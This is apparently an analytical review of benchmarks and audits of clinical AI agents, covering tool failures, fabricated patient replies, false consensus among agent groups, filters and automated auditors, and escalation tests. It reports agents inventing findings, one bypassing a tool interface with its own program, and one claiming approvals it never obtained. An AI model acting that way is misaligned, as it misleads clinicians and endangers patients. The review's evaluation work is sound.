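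Only the free text of the telephone note contradicted the plan, so the checker would have had to read and understand the note to catch this. Comparing the plan with the coded record would not have been enough, because the coded diagnosis, "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", is compatible with both forms.

The same run also shows that it can be unclear whether an unplaced order is an error. Liu and colleagues mark the agent down for mentioning a cardiology referral without creating it. But one passage of the plan calls for the referral only if the patient's blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. If the agent was following that passage, it had no reason to place the order yet.

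Omissions and false statements need different kinds of checks. A verifier that compares each claim in a note with the record could catch the missing pantoprazole, but it would approve a note that was accurate but incomplete. Catching missing searches, and much of what went wrong in PhysicianBench, would instead take a list of required steps.

PhysicianBench gave its agents neither kind of check, so their scores cannot show how much one would have helped. Tang and Wang come closer to this question by scoring each run on how well the agent confirmed important facts before acting and confirmed the result afterwards. GPT-5.5 scored 0.46 out of 1 for this verification, compared with 0.87 for completing the required care actions.

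They then added a layer of software that supplies evidence, tracks the workflow, helps the agent recover from errors and supports verification. GPT-5.5's score on the tasks rose from 38% to 45% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 17% to 22%, while Qwen3.7-Max's fell from 20% to 19%. Better checking may have had little to do with the gain, because the layer changed many things at once and GPT-5.5's verification score rose only to 0.50. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since Tang and Wang report a rise from 31% to 72% for GPT-5.5 on a sample of 20 of these tasks.

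### Why running the task again is not enough

GPT-5.5 tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time, so running each task several times would help a hospital less than if failures were random. The model solved 46.3% of tasks in a single run. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would have solved about 10% (0.463³) in all three runs, but it solved 28%.

The published scores are enough to work out how many tasks GPT-5.5 solved once, twice, three times or never.

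| Successful runs out of three | Tasks expected if failures were random | Actual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 38 |
| One | 40 | 13 |
| Two | 35 | 21 |
| Three | 10 | 28 |

Many more tasks fall at both extremes than chance would produce, so the failures cluster on particular tasks, as expected from the argument about difficult patients. Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. It solved 18% of tasks in all three runs, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

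If the hospital ran GPT-5.5 three times on every task and could always recognise a correct run, it would get correct results for 62 of the 100 tasks, up from about 46 with a single run. If it went by the majority instead, it would get only 49, the number of tasks GPT-5.5 solved in at least two of the three runs. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on having a good checker.

The other 38 tasks need a different approach. Three runs are too few to show that a task is beyond the model, because a model that solves a task one time in five will still fail it three times in a row about half the time. But many of these tasks probably contain something that the agent regularly misses, such as a safety warning or a type of record it doesn't search, and the same model is likely to miss it again on a new attempt. Some failures may also be the test's fault, because a checkpoint is stricter than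 good practice requires.

### What simulations leave out about harm

*PhysicianBench* and similar tests measure whether an agent meets a standard, and their results can greatly overstate or understate the harm it would cause patients. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) places tests of simulated workflows between simple question-and-answer tests and prospective studies in real clinics. Of these three methods, only prospective studies can count injuries to patients.

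Failing a checkpoint doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's error would injure a patient. The overall score treats a plan without a follow-up date the same as a plan with the wrong hormone treatment, since both fail the task. An agent can also pass a checkpoint despite making a dangerous error. For example, a program that looks for the expected prescription will find it even if the agent also ordered a harmful one. Other checkpoints may catch the extra order, but only if a rubric covers it or the agent mentions it in its note.

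The simulations also leave out the people around the agent. In a hospital, a pharmacist might question the fludrocortisone, or the patient might mention that her doctor told her she had the secondary form. But a hurried doctor might also sign the plan because it was long and well written. PhysicianBench includes none of these people, and Liu and colleagues list work with simulated doctors and patients as a next step.

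The failure rates also do not carry over to ordinary care. PhysicianBench uses cases chosen for their complexity, and PhysAssistBench draws on a single American dataset with many intensive-care patients. An agent that fails half of the specialist consultations might do much better on repeat prescriptions, or it might run into problems there that neither test includes.

Some errors may come from the simulation itself. When a KlinikeBench case contains no information on a point, the tool may return a default value that an agent could mistake for a real finding. PhysAssistBench fixes the patient's answers in advance, so a badly worded question cannot produce a misleading answer the way it might in a real consultation.

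PhysicianBench starts every task on a fresh copy of the server and deletes it afterwards. This makes the results repeatable, but it also keeps a false entry from misleading anyone who uses the record later, which is how it could do the most damage. The plan that named the wrong disease in the adrenal case was deleted with the server, but in a real record it would have stayed in the chart, where the next doctor or agent could have read it as the patient's history.

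## Audits of what agents did step by step

PhysicianBench and most similar tests grade an agent's final output, such as an order or a note. An audit goes through the agent's traces and counts what happened in the steps before that output. Three research teams have audited medical agents this way. They studied an agent that looks up drug information, one that interviews simulated patients, and groups of agents that discuss a case. Audits are good evidence of how often a fault occurs but weaker evidence of its cause, because the teams don't change one thing and rerun the agent.

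### Failed tool calls in a drug-therapy agent

*CURE-Bench* is a competition in which AI systems answer questions about choosing drugs and planning treatment. It drew 398 teams, according to the organisers' announcement (Zitnik Lab, *NeurIPS CUREBench*, 2025). In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge* (2026), Demirhan, Ma and colleagues audited their own entry, which answered 69.6% of the hidden test questions correctly.

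The design appears in *Plan–Act–Verify* (2025). A planner first lists the facts a question requires and proposes tool calls. A second agent then sends calls to sources on an approved list, including US drug labels and the chemical database PubChem. The system condenses the results into snippets that name their source, and a model uses them to choose one lettered answer.

The team reviewed the tool-call logs, answer letters and written explanations for 2,079 test questions. They counted 342,515 calls that failed because a required parameter was missing, which made up more than 99% of all tool failures. That is about 165 failed calls per question, far more than a planner would plausibly generate for a multiple-choice question. Software may have sent the same faulty calls repeatedly, in which case a few defects could account for most of the total. The count also doesn't show what share of all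 calls failed.

A failed tool call can leave the model to answer from memory. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of four antibiotics is safest for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The agent calls the drug label search but leaves out the drug's name, so the service returns an error instead of a snippet about interactions. The model still has to choose an answer in the last step, so it relies on what it learned in training. Its explanation can read just as well as one based on a drug label.

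In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a typical deployment prompt and found no dishonest answers when a tool openly reported an error. Because the model could write freely, it could reply that the lookup had failed, which is not an option on a multiple-choice test.

Demirhan and colleagues' counts show that many lookups returned nothing, but not what the model did next. The best evidence on that is indirect. Their version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned (given extra training) for this task, scored 67.1% without tools and 69.6% with them, a difference of about 50 questions. Evidently, the model didn't need lookups for most of the questions it got right. However, the scores would look much the same if the lookups had worked and had mostly confirmed answers the model would have given anyway.

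Other entrants gained more from outside information. *CureAgent* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) reports that web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 67.8% to 74.8% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 71.0% to 81.3%. Useful evidence was therefore available, but the audited agent seems to have obtained little of it. The comparison is loose because the models and the tools both differed. A direct test would compare questions where at least one lookup succeeded with questions where none did, and would check the explanations for facts attributed to a label that no lookup had returned.

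Individual traces from other agents do show a model doing the work itself when a tool fails. *Meissa* (2026), a paper about an agent that reads medical images, describes a case in which an image-analysis tool crashed. The model inspected the X-ray itself, named a fracture in the eighth rib and, with help from another tool's report, chose the correct answer. It did so in 10 of the 14 cases in which recovery from a tool error was possible. A doctor would probably welcome the recovery, but would also want to know that the finding came from the model and not from the tool.

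#### The repeated questions

Demirhan and colleagues also found that when a question appeared more than once, the agent gave a different letter in 154 of 155 repeats. They call this extreme instability.

The result is too extreme for instability to explain. An agent that picked at random from four options would choose the same letter about a quarter of the time, so about 39 of the 155 repeats would match. Shuffling the options between the two copies would also leave about 39 matches, even if the agent chose the same drug every time. The result is also hard to reconcile with the agent's 70% accuracy on the whole test. If both copies had the same correct letter, two different answers could not both be right, so the agent would have answered only about half of these questions correctly.

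The pairs probably differ in some systematic way. Demirhan and colleagues identified the repeats by their stems, the text before the answer options. Two questions can share a stem but have different options and different correct letters. If that happened here, a change of letter would often be correct.

Ordinary variation between runs is better documented. Xie and Zhang ran TxAgent, the competition's baseline agent, up to 60 times per question and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to about 74.2%, with most of the gain in the first 15 runs. They also added a program that forces the same response to identical questions, though that response can still be wrong.

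#### Evidence fetched but not used

TxAgent failed differently from the audited entry. Its developers had trained it specifically to call biomedical tools. Xie and Zhang examined 73 wrong answers it gave among 413 validation questions and found that most of the errors came after the tool calls.

| Type of failure | Share of the 73 wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning or retrieval | 65.8% |
| Final answer in a form that software could not read | 19.2% |
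| Instructions about the format ignored | 12.3% |

In the large majority of the first group, the agent gathered enough evidence but did not base its answer on it. These runs would have passed a check that every call had succeeded. The other two groups, almost a third of the total, involved problems with the form of the answer. In some of those runs, the agent may have identified the right drug.

Xie and Zhang blame TxAgent's small underlying model for much of this. When they passed its findings to Gemini 2.5 Flash for the final decision, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 74.7%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 63.1%. So TxAgent had gathered useful evidence but had not made full use of it.

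### Invented replies and test results in simulated consultations

Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, looked for information that an agent had never received. They ran Meta's Llama-4 model in OpenManus, an open-source agent framework with tools for searching the web, running code and editing text. The agent played the doctor in 414 AgentClinic cases, 214 adapted from US medical exam questions and 200 from the records of hospital inpatients.

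The team tested the original software and two customised versions, all using the same model. For the first customised version, they told the agent to act as a physician's assistant and gave it examples meant to limit hallucination. For the second, they also encouraged it to use tools when it was uncertain.

| System | Exam cases correct | Inpatient cases correct | Tokens per exam case | Time per exam case |
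|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 21.0% | 14,576 | 32 s |
| Original OpenManus | 48.1% | 24.0% | 92,954 | 39 s |
| With assistant prompt | 56.5% | 28.0% | 142,316 | 55 s |
| With assistant prompt and more tool use | 60.3% | 27.5% | 168,957 | 69 s |

The last version used almost 12 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as Llama-4 alone and took twice as long. Its accuracy was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a separate set of 862 hard multiple-choice questions, the original OpenManus scored significantly higher than Llama-4 (30.3% against 23.2%) but used about 100 times as many tokens.

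Reviewers looked for hallucinations by comparing the agent's reasoning and dialogue with the patient's record. They counted cases where the agent asked the patient a question and later reasoned from a reply the patient never gave, and cases where it stated a test result it never requested. These narrow definitions exclude other errors, such as false statements about medicine.

Adding the exam and inpatient cases together gives the following totals.

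| Version | Cases with an invention | Inventions | Blocked | Not blocked | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 406 of 414 | 1,516 | 1,106 (73%) | 410 | 287 (69%) |
| With assistant prompt | 386 of 414 | 1,032 | 839 (81%) | 193 | 153 (37%) |
| With assistant prompt and more tool use | 402 of 414 | 986 | 814 (83%) | 172 | 144 (35%) |

The agent invented something in more than 90% of cases, whichever version the team used. The share was above 95% in five of the six sets of cases. The paper reports 96.5% for the sixth set, which used the assistant prompt on exam cases, but its count of 193 out of 214 is 90.2%.

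#### What the filter blocked

The filter was a second instance of Llama-4, which converted the agent's output into the format of the dialogue and removed invented content. Liu, Carrero and colleagues report that their safeguards resolved 89.9% of hallucinations. That figure appears to compare the 1,516 inventions in the original version with the 155 they say remained in the last one, a fall of 89.8%. But this comparison measures the combined effect of new prompts, more tool use and the filter. Measured within each version, the filter blocked 73% of inventions at first and 83% in the last version.

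The 155 figure is also doubtful, because subtracting the paper's count of blocked fabrications from its count of generated ones gives 172. With 172, the overall reduction is 88.7%. This correction makes little difference, but a hospital that expected the filter alone to stop nine in ten fabrications would let through nearly twice as many as it had planned for.

The number of unblocked inventions fell by 58% in the last version, for two reasons that contributed about equally. The agent invented about a third less, and the share of inventions that got past the filter also fell by about a third, from 27% to 17%. Some of the remaining inventions may have got through because the filter ran on the same model as the agent and missed the same errors. This is unconfirmed, since nobody ran a different model as the filter on the same outputs.

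Reviewers counted an invention as "blocked" if the doctor's words to the patient did not treat it as an established fact. An agent could keep an invented fever out of its next message and still rely on it when choosing a diagnosis. Reviewers classed all other inventions as having affected the diagnosis, without testing whether the diagnosis would have changed without them. The effect of inventions on the agent's decision is therefore uncertain in both groups.

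#### Why affected cases were not less accurate

Diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in cases where the agent invented details. Liu, Carrero and colleagues suggest that an invention may have led the agent to gather more information, which then helped. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a patient has a fever might order a blood test it would otherwise have skipped. Testing this idea would require counting the questions and tests that followed each invention.

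One simpler explanation is that the comparison included hardly any cases without inventions. In the last version, the agent invented something in all but 12 of the 414 cases, so the "unaffected" group consists almost entirely of cases whose inventions reviewers classed as blocked. If blocked inventions still influenced the agent's reasoning, the two groups would have similar accuracy even if inventions lowered accuracy a lot.

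The groups were also small. The last version had 77 affected and 137 unaffected exam cases. With groups of that size, accuracy would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A 10-point drop would matter greatly in a clinic but could easily be missed.

Many invented findings were probably good guesses. A model whose working diagnosis is appendicitis will tend to invent pain in the lower right abdomen, which most patients with appendicitis have. Such a guess doesn't change a correct diagnosis, just as the invented creatinine of 1.4 didn't change the rivaroxaban dose, but it makes a wrong diagnosis look better supported than it is.

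The audit's main weakness is its age. Llama-4 answered at best 60% of the exam cases correctly, while the current models in KlinikeBench reach about 90% on a different set of cases. Newer models may invent patient replies far less often. The audit also relied on manual review, and its methods section gives no measure of how well reviewers agreed, so the exact counts are less reliable than the large differences between versions.

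### False consensus among several agents

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents that discuss a case check one another. Its audit method, MedAgentAudit, covers six multi-agent designs. In some, agents play named specialists and a lead agent combines their views. In others, general medical agents debate until they agree, or vote.

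The team ran each design with four models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, three with text only and three with medical images, for a total of 14,400 cases. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, so the "radiologist" and the "surgeon" differed only in their instructions and in what they had read.

To decide which failures to count, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the errors in 720 logs. Two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types of failure, and two experts then independently applied these types to another 360 logs. The experts agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and found no further types. For the main audit, Gemini 3 Flash read the discussions at set points and marked each type of failure as present or absent, without intervening.

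| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats its initial view without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| A specialist role adds no specialist reasoning | 42.73% |
| The group accepts a view because of the speaker's role (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| The assigned specialty does not suit the question | 22.71% |
| The group contradicts its own earlier conclusion | 18.53% |
| An agent states an observation that the case does not support | 16.63% |
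| Agents leave a conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
| The final answer combines incompatible arguments | 5.48% |
| The majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| An agent ignores the image or text that the question requires | 4.59% |

Some rows cover only the designs in which the failure could occur. For example, the figure for unsuitable specialties comes from designs that choose specialists for each case.

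#### From a misreading to a unanimous error

In one of the image cases, an agent first chose the correct answer, option A, for a pathology picture. But it described the specimen's label as a "surgical clamp" and the picture as a view of an operation. Checking only the answer would have missed these errors, while checking the reasoning could have caught them at this step, but only if the checker looked at the picture.

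The other agents then received the false description as text during the discussion and did not correct it. The discussion reinforced the surgical interpretation, and the group eventually agreed on option B, which was wrong. A clinician who received that result would have seen several agents in full agreement, with no trace of the correct answer that one of them had given at the start.

Neither deferring to a specialist nor following the majority solved this problem. In a case about a pelvic scan, two specialists kept answer A in the second round, but the lead agent switched the group's answer to B because the agent labelled as a radiologist preferred it. In a brain scan case, the radiology agent correctly saw that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal and the group went with the majority. A rule that always trusted the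 radiologist would have corrected the error in the second case, but it would also have made overriding the other specialists, as the lead agent did in the first case, routine.

Agents can also agree on an answer for conflicting reasons. In one cancer question, three specialist agents all chose option E but used incompatible rules for staging the lymph nodes. The lead agent called the differences a matter of terminology. A doctor would want to know which rule was correct, because the rule could determine the next patient's treatment even if it made no difference here.

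A review can help when it goes back to the evidence. Zhu, Gu and colleagues describe a discussion about placing breathing tubes in a helicopter. One reviewer objected that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes, and asked whether the study had measured anything besides successful placement. This changed the discussion by raising a point that the earlier agents had missed.

#### Which rates matter

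The audit found repeated views in 98.42% of cases, but this is one of its least informative figures about harm. A case counts if any agent repeats itself at any audited step, so longer discussions have more chances to qualify. The rate at individual steps was still very high, at 86.89%. But repeating a correct view is harmless, and there may be little to add to a short exam question. The 98.42% figure shows that a later agent's agreement is rarely an independent opinion, but it doesn't show that the first opinion was wrong.

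The 5.11% rate for overridden correct minorities can make a serious fault look rare, because a group can override a correct minority only when there is one, and in many cases all the agents agree from the start. The share of correct minorities that were overridden would better measure how well a group handles dissent. In the second and third rounds, where disagreement is more common, the rate was between 17% and 19%.

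Zhu, Gu and colleagues also report that the rate of authority bias rose during the discussion, from 35.30% when the lead agent first combined the views to 63.23% in the second round and 68.75% in the third. They interpret this as the bias getting stronger, but it could equally reflect a change in the mix of cases. In several of the designs, a second round takes place only if the agents fail to agree in the first, so the easy cases drop out and the rate would rise even if the lead agent behaved the same way every time. A change in the mix could also explain why unresolved conflicts in one design jumped from 4.7% at the first review to 76.4% in the next round of analysis. Following the same cases through all their rounds would separate the two explanations.

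Collaboration had mixed effects on accuracy. It helped with some combinations of model and dataset, but when the model was already strong, many groups scored below a single copy of it. This fits the earlier argument about shared blind spots.

Assigning roles to agents made matters worse in some designs. The assigned specialties did not suit the task for 78.69% of questions about pathology images. One group judging a slide of cervical tissue included a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. Adding a pathologist role would at least direct the model's attention to the right features, although it would not improve the model's underlying ability to interpret images.

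#### How far to trust the automated auditor

The 14,400 cases were too many for people to read, so the rates depend on Gemini 3 Flash's judgement. To test it, the team sampled 20 flagged and 20 unflagged instances for each type of failure, 400 in all. Three medical experts reviewed each instance without seeing the model's verdict, and a majority vote settled each one.

The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged instances (24%) and found 6 real failures among the 200 unflagged ones (3%). They sometimes disagreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.631), which is unsurprising for questions such as whether an agent has shown enough specialist knowledge.

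The 48 rejections suggest that the reported rates are too high, but the rates for rarer failures may be too low. Suppose the auditor flags 5% of cases for a certain failure, and the overall error rates apply. It then correctly flags about 3.8% of all cases, but misses failures in 3% of the 95% it doesn't flag, which is another 2.9% of all cases. The true rate would be close to 7%, and the auditor would have caught fewer than six in ten of the failures. Its published sensitivity of 96.5% comes from a sample in which half the instances were flagged, so it doesn't apply to rare failures.

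For unsupported observations, the category most relevant to hallucination, the published scores imply that experts rejected 7 of the 20 flags and found 2 failures among the 20 unflagged instances. Correcting the reported 16.63% for these errors gives a rate of about 19%. With only 20 instances in each group, one different verdict would move the estimate by up to 4 points. The validation also sampled individual steps, while the headline rates count whole cases. A range of one case in ten to one in four is therefore a fairer summary than 16.63%.

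Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, was also one of the four models under audit in each group of datasets, so in a quarter of the cases it judged discussions among copies of itself. If it misread an image the same way the agents did, it would have no basis for flagging their description. The experts could catch such misses only in the small sample they reviewed.

### Missing evidence and faulty interfaces

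In all of these audits, agents often carried on when evidence was missing or wrong. The drug agent gave answers despite hundreds of thousands of failed lookups. OpenManus reasoned from replies that no patient had given, and groups of agents discussed a surgical clamp that wasn't in the image. The drug audit is the weakest of these cases because its counts don't show which answers lacked evidence.

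Two of the faults would be easy to find in a trace. A program can check whether a fact that the agent attributes to a drug label came from a successful call, and whether the patient replied before the agent used the reply. Neither check needs medical knowledge, although matching free text to log entries can be awkward. The misread slide is harder to find because the trace records only the agent's description, so a person or another model has to look at the image again.

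Some faults come from the interface, meaning that changing the software around the model would remove them without changing the model itself. Missing parameters are the clearest candidate. The software could fill in a drug name that the question already contains, or reject the call and name the missing field. In *Cura 1T*, a corrected test set-up helped raise the MedAgentBench score, which also suggests that some faults lie outside the model.

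Some of OpenManus's invented replies may also have come from the design of the loop. The agent could take up to five reasoning steps, but the patient could respond only to a message in the dialogue. If the agent thought of a question at the second step and kept reasoning, it had no reply to work with and often invented one. Ending the agent's turn whenever it asks a question might prevent much of this, but Liu, Carrero and colleagues did not test that change.

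Interface problems can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 diagnosed only 1.4% of the exam cases correctly in AgentClinic, yet it scored 28.8% on the hard multiple-choice questions, close to the best system. In the image-based AgentClinic cases, it failed to give any diagnosis more than 93% of the time. Liu, Carrero and colleagues attribute its poor results to internal safety restrictions. Whatever the reason, the 1.4% score measures how rarely the model completed the exercise and is weak evidence about its medical reasoning.

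A clear error message does not always help, however. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of long administrative workflows in healthcare, includes a trace in which an agent left out a prefix that every tool name required. The error message listed the correct names, but the agent did not notice the difference. It tried to bypass the system by writing its own program to reach the tools, and used up its budget without making one valid call. The problem would have been avoided if the software had accepted names without the prefix or if the agent had used the names in the error message.

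Another agent in the same test prepared a request for authorisation and stopped, although the system showed that the request was not ready and listed 16 required fields that were still empty. The agent had already found all the answers in the chart and the insurance records. The interface had correctly shown what was missing, so the failure was the agent's decision to finish. The software could still have provided a check on the agent by refusing to close the task.

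A third agent's closing message confidently described the nurse's review and the doctor's approval, but the agent had not called any of the tools that would have carried them out. Better error messages can't fix this problem, because an agent only receives them when it calls a tool.

The groups of agents in MedAgentAudit did not use outside tools, so missing parameters and rejected requests cannot explain their failures. Designers still control the order in which agents speak and the rules for reaching agreement, and they could require each agent to examine the image before reading anyone else's description. That would protect the correct minority view in the brain scan case from some of the pressure to conform, but it would not help an agent that mistakes a specimen label for a surgical clamp.

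## Controlled experiments on what triggers the errors

To find out what causes errors like those in the audits, researchers have to change one condition, keep the rest the same, and see whether the error rate changes. The experiments so far vary how much a model reasons, which tools it has, whether its input contains a false detail, and whether a patient's situation changes partway through. Nearly all of them test models that answer questions rather than agents that work in a loop.

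### Reasoning step by step

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before its conclusion. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons.

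That percentage is the share of comparisons in which the instruction helped, not the amount by which it cut hallucination. For example, the instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%, which eliminated about three quarters of its errors.

Kim and colleagues think that writing out the steps lets a model catch its own mistakes. The comparison doesn't test that explanation, because a model that reasons first also does more computation before answering. A study could test it by counting the mistakes that appear in the early steps and disappear before the conclusion.

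General-purpose models hallucinated less than models with medical training. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The two groups also differ in size, age and developer, so this doesn't show that medical training causes hallucination. A fair test would compare one model before and after medical training. Still, a hospital choosing a model can't assume that one labeled "medical" will hallucinate less.

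Physicians then examined the remaining hallucinations and traced 64–72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. They read the models' answers about case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and marked the type and risk level of each false passage. The models had to put events in chronological order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. These tasks gave the models many chances to make reasoning errors, because a case report already contains the patient's facts and ordering events tests temporal reasoning. Questions about rare drug doses would probably have revealed more gaps in knowledge.

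The physicians' figure, like the audits in the previous section, comes from judging finished answers. An experiment would give the model a correct timeline and check whether the error went away.

None of the models had to search a patient's record or place an order. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning should carry over best when an agent interprets data it already has, such as when it calculates creatinine clearance from a creatinine level it has read. In an earlier version of the paper, models also received search results, which helped less when a model could not reconcile them with what it had learned in training. TxAgent had a similar problem when it gathered good evidence and then ignored it.

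### When the right tool is missing

Outside medicine, more reasoning can make one kind of hallucination worse. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that could be answered only with one of 296 tools, then removed those tools. The model had no tools for one set of questions and an irrelevant tool for the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that the task was impossible. A second model counted a hallucination whenever the first one invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. A clinical equivalent would be an agent asked for a patient's potassium level today in a hospital that never connected the agent to the laboratory search tool.

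In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Both versions had the same training data and rewards, but one called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
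|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The version that reasoned first also became much better at using tools when the right ones were available. Part of the rise in its hallucination rate may therefore come from how thoroughly it learned to call tools, rather than from the reasoning itself. Relative to the gain in score, its hallucination rate without tools still rose about twice as much as the direct version's. A closer comparison would stop the reasoning version's training when its score reached 0.28 and test it then.

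Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the hallucination rates, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned to call tools too often. A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the result either, since the tool-trained model's score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

The model's internal representations provide weaker evidence. Training on mathematics changed its representations of mathematics problems only slightly, and those of tool questions much more. This difference could be a cause of the hallucinations, or it could just reflect that the model had practised mathematics problems and not tool questions. Yin and colleagues say this analysis is not a full causal account.

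Kim and colleagues found that reasoning reduces hallucination and Yin and colleagues found that reasoning increases it, but the two results mostly concern different situations. Kim's medical questions had answers that a model could work out or recall. Yin's tool questions could not be answered, so more reasoning could only make an invented answer more elaborate. In the rivaroxaban case, step-by-step reasoning would help an agent apply the kidney formula correctly but would not supply the missing creatinine value.

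The results for Qwen3 models are in some tension with those of Kim and colleagues. Users can switch these models' thinking mode on or off without retraining, which is close to what Kim and colleagues did with a prompt. Switching it on raised the hallucination rate in all four comparisons. Most of the increases were small. With no tools, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from roughly 12 questions to 16. Its increase with an irrelevant tool, from 36.2% to 56.8%, is harder to dismiss. The best reading of both papers is that reasoning helps when the evidence is available and can hurt when it is missing. Nobody has yet tested this by giving one model a set of clinical tasks, half of which lack a necessary result.

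How far the finding applies to clinical agents is uncertain, because the models were small and each test covered a single step. In the tests where no tool existed, the user asked for the tool by name, which may have encouraged the model to assume it existed. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers when a tool openly reported an error, so the 90% rate does not hold for every reasoning model. The direction of the effect still matters, because developers now train most leading models to reason and an agent will sometimes lack the tool it needs.

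### False details in the input

Other experiments put the falsehood into the input. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 invented patient cases that physicians had validated. Each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". A case counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail instead of questioning it.

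Six models each answered under three conditions: normal settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely words. The prompt reduced the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, so these errors do not come from random variation in word choice.

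The effect of a warning seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. Yin and colleagues told their reasoning-trained model not to use any tool it had not been given, and its hallucination rate when it had no tools fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Retraining the model on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered its score on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. An agent trained to be more honest about missing tools may therefore also be less likely to use the tools it has.

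Omar and colleagues measured whether a model accepted the false detail, not whether its diagnosis or treatment changed. A paragraph about a non-existent blood test could be harmless if the plan is otherwise sound. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) raises this problem in an audit of orthodontic advice from five models. Of the 100 questions, 45 named something that does not exist. Allaf and Ozcan graded the unsupported content by its likely consequences, since a fabricated treatment protocol is more likely to do harm than a fabricated citation.

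In all three conditions, the models had no record in which to check the suspicious detail. An agent with a record could search for the "serum neurostatin" result and find nothing, which might make it more sceptical. But the false entries most likely to mislead an agent look ordinary. A second agent that finds the creatinine of 0.9 in a note has less reason to question it than these models had to question an invented test.

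heise online's *Medical False Statements* describes a larger experiment that comes closer to that situation. Doctors inserted false recommendations into real discharge letters, such as advice to soothe the oesophagus with a daily glass of cold milk. The researchers sent more than 3.4 million queries to 20 models, and also tested misinformation from Reddit. The models were more likely to accept misinformation from the doctors' letters than from social media. Giving more weight to clinical documents is sensible in general, but a clinical agent works almost entirely from such documents, including any that another agent has written.

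The age of the models limits all of these findings. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, although newer ones are not necessarily better. An article by Respan for AI engineers cites a 2026 follow-up that put GPT-5 at 65%, above GPT-4o's 53%. That figure is second-hand and needs checking against the study.

### Changes that should make an agent hand over

In a clinic, new information can turn a routine request into an urgent one. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested whether models notice. They wrote 40 short scenarios about updating notes, finding evidence, answering patients' messages and routing calls to a nurse line. Each scenario has a clean version with complete information, which serves as the control, and four altered versions:

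- In the *missing* version, a fact that the decision depends on is gone.
- In the *stale* version, an outdated automatic summary appears after the newer information and contradicts it.
- In the *conflict* version, two sources disagree, or the patient plays down worrying findings.
- In the *late-risk* version, a warning sign arrives after the request.

The model must answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a human. For a routine refill of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, it should answer. If the dose is missing, it should ask. If a late message mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss, which suggest too much thyroid hormone, it should escalate.

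Zheng and colleagues used two wordings of each version, for a total of 400 episodes. They set aside 80 for tuning and report results on the other 320, of which 100 require escalation. The figures below are for the model when its prompt tells it to look for these problems and warns that a missed escalation is worse than an unnecessary one.

| Model | Acceptable action, clean version | Acceptable action, conflict version | Escalations missed |
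|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The altered information changed how well the models chose, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the correct action usually changes too. A program that always answered would do well on clean episodes and fail nearly all the conflicts, but its failures would not come from misunderstanding the information. Qwen3-1.7B came close to this, answering in 91% of the episodes that called for escalation. Gemma-3-4B instead asked for clarification so often that it did better on conflicts than on clean episodes.

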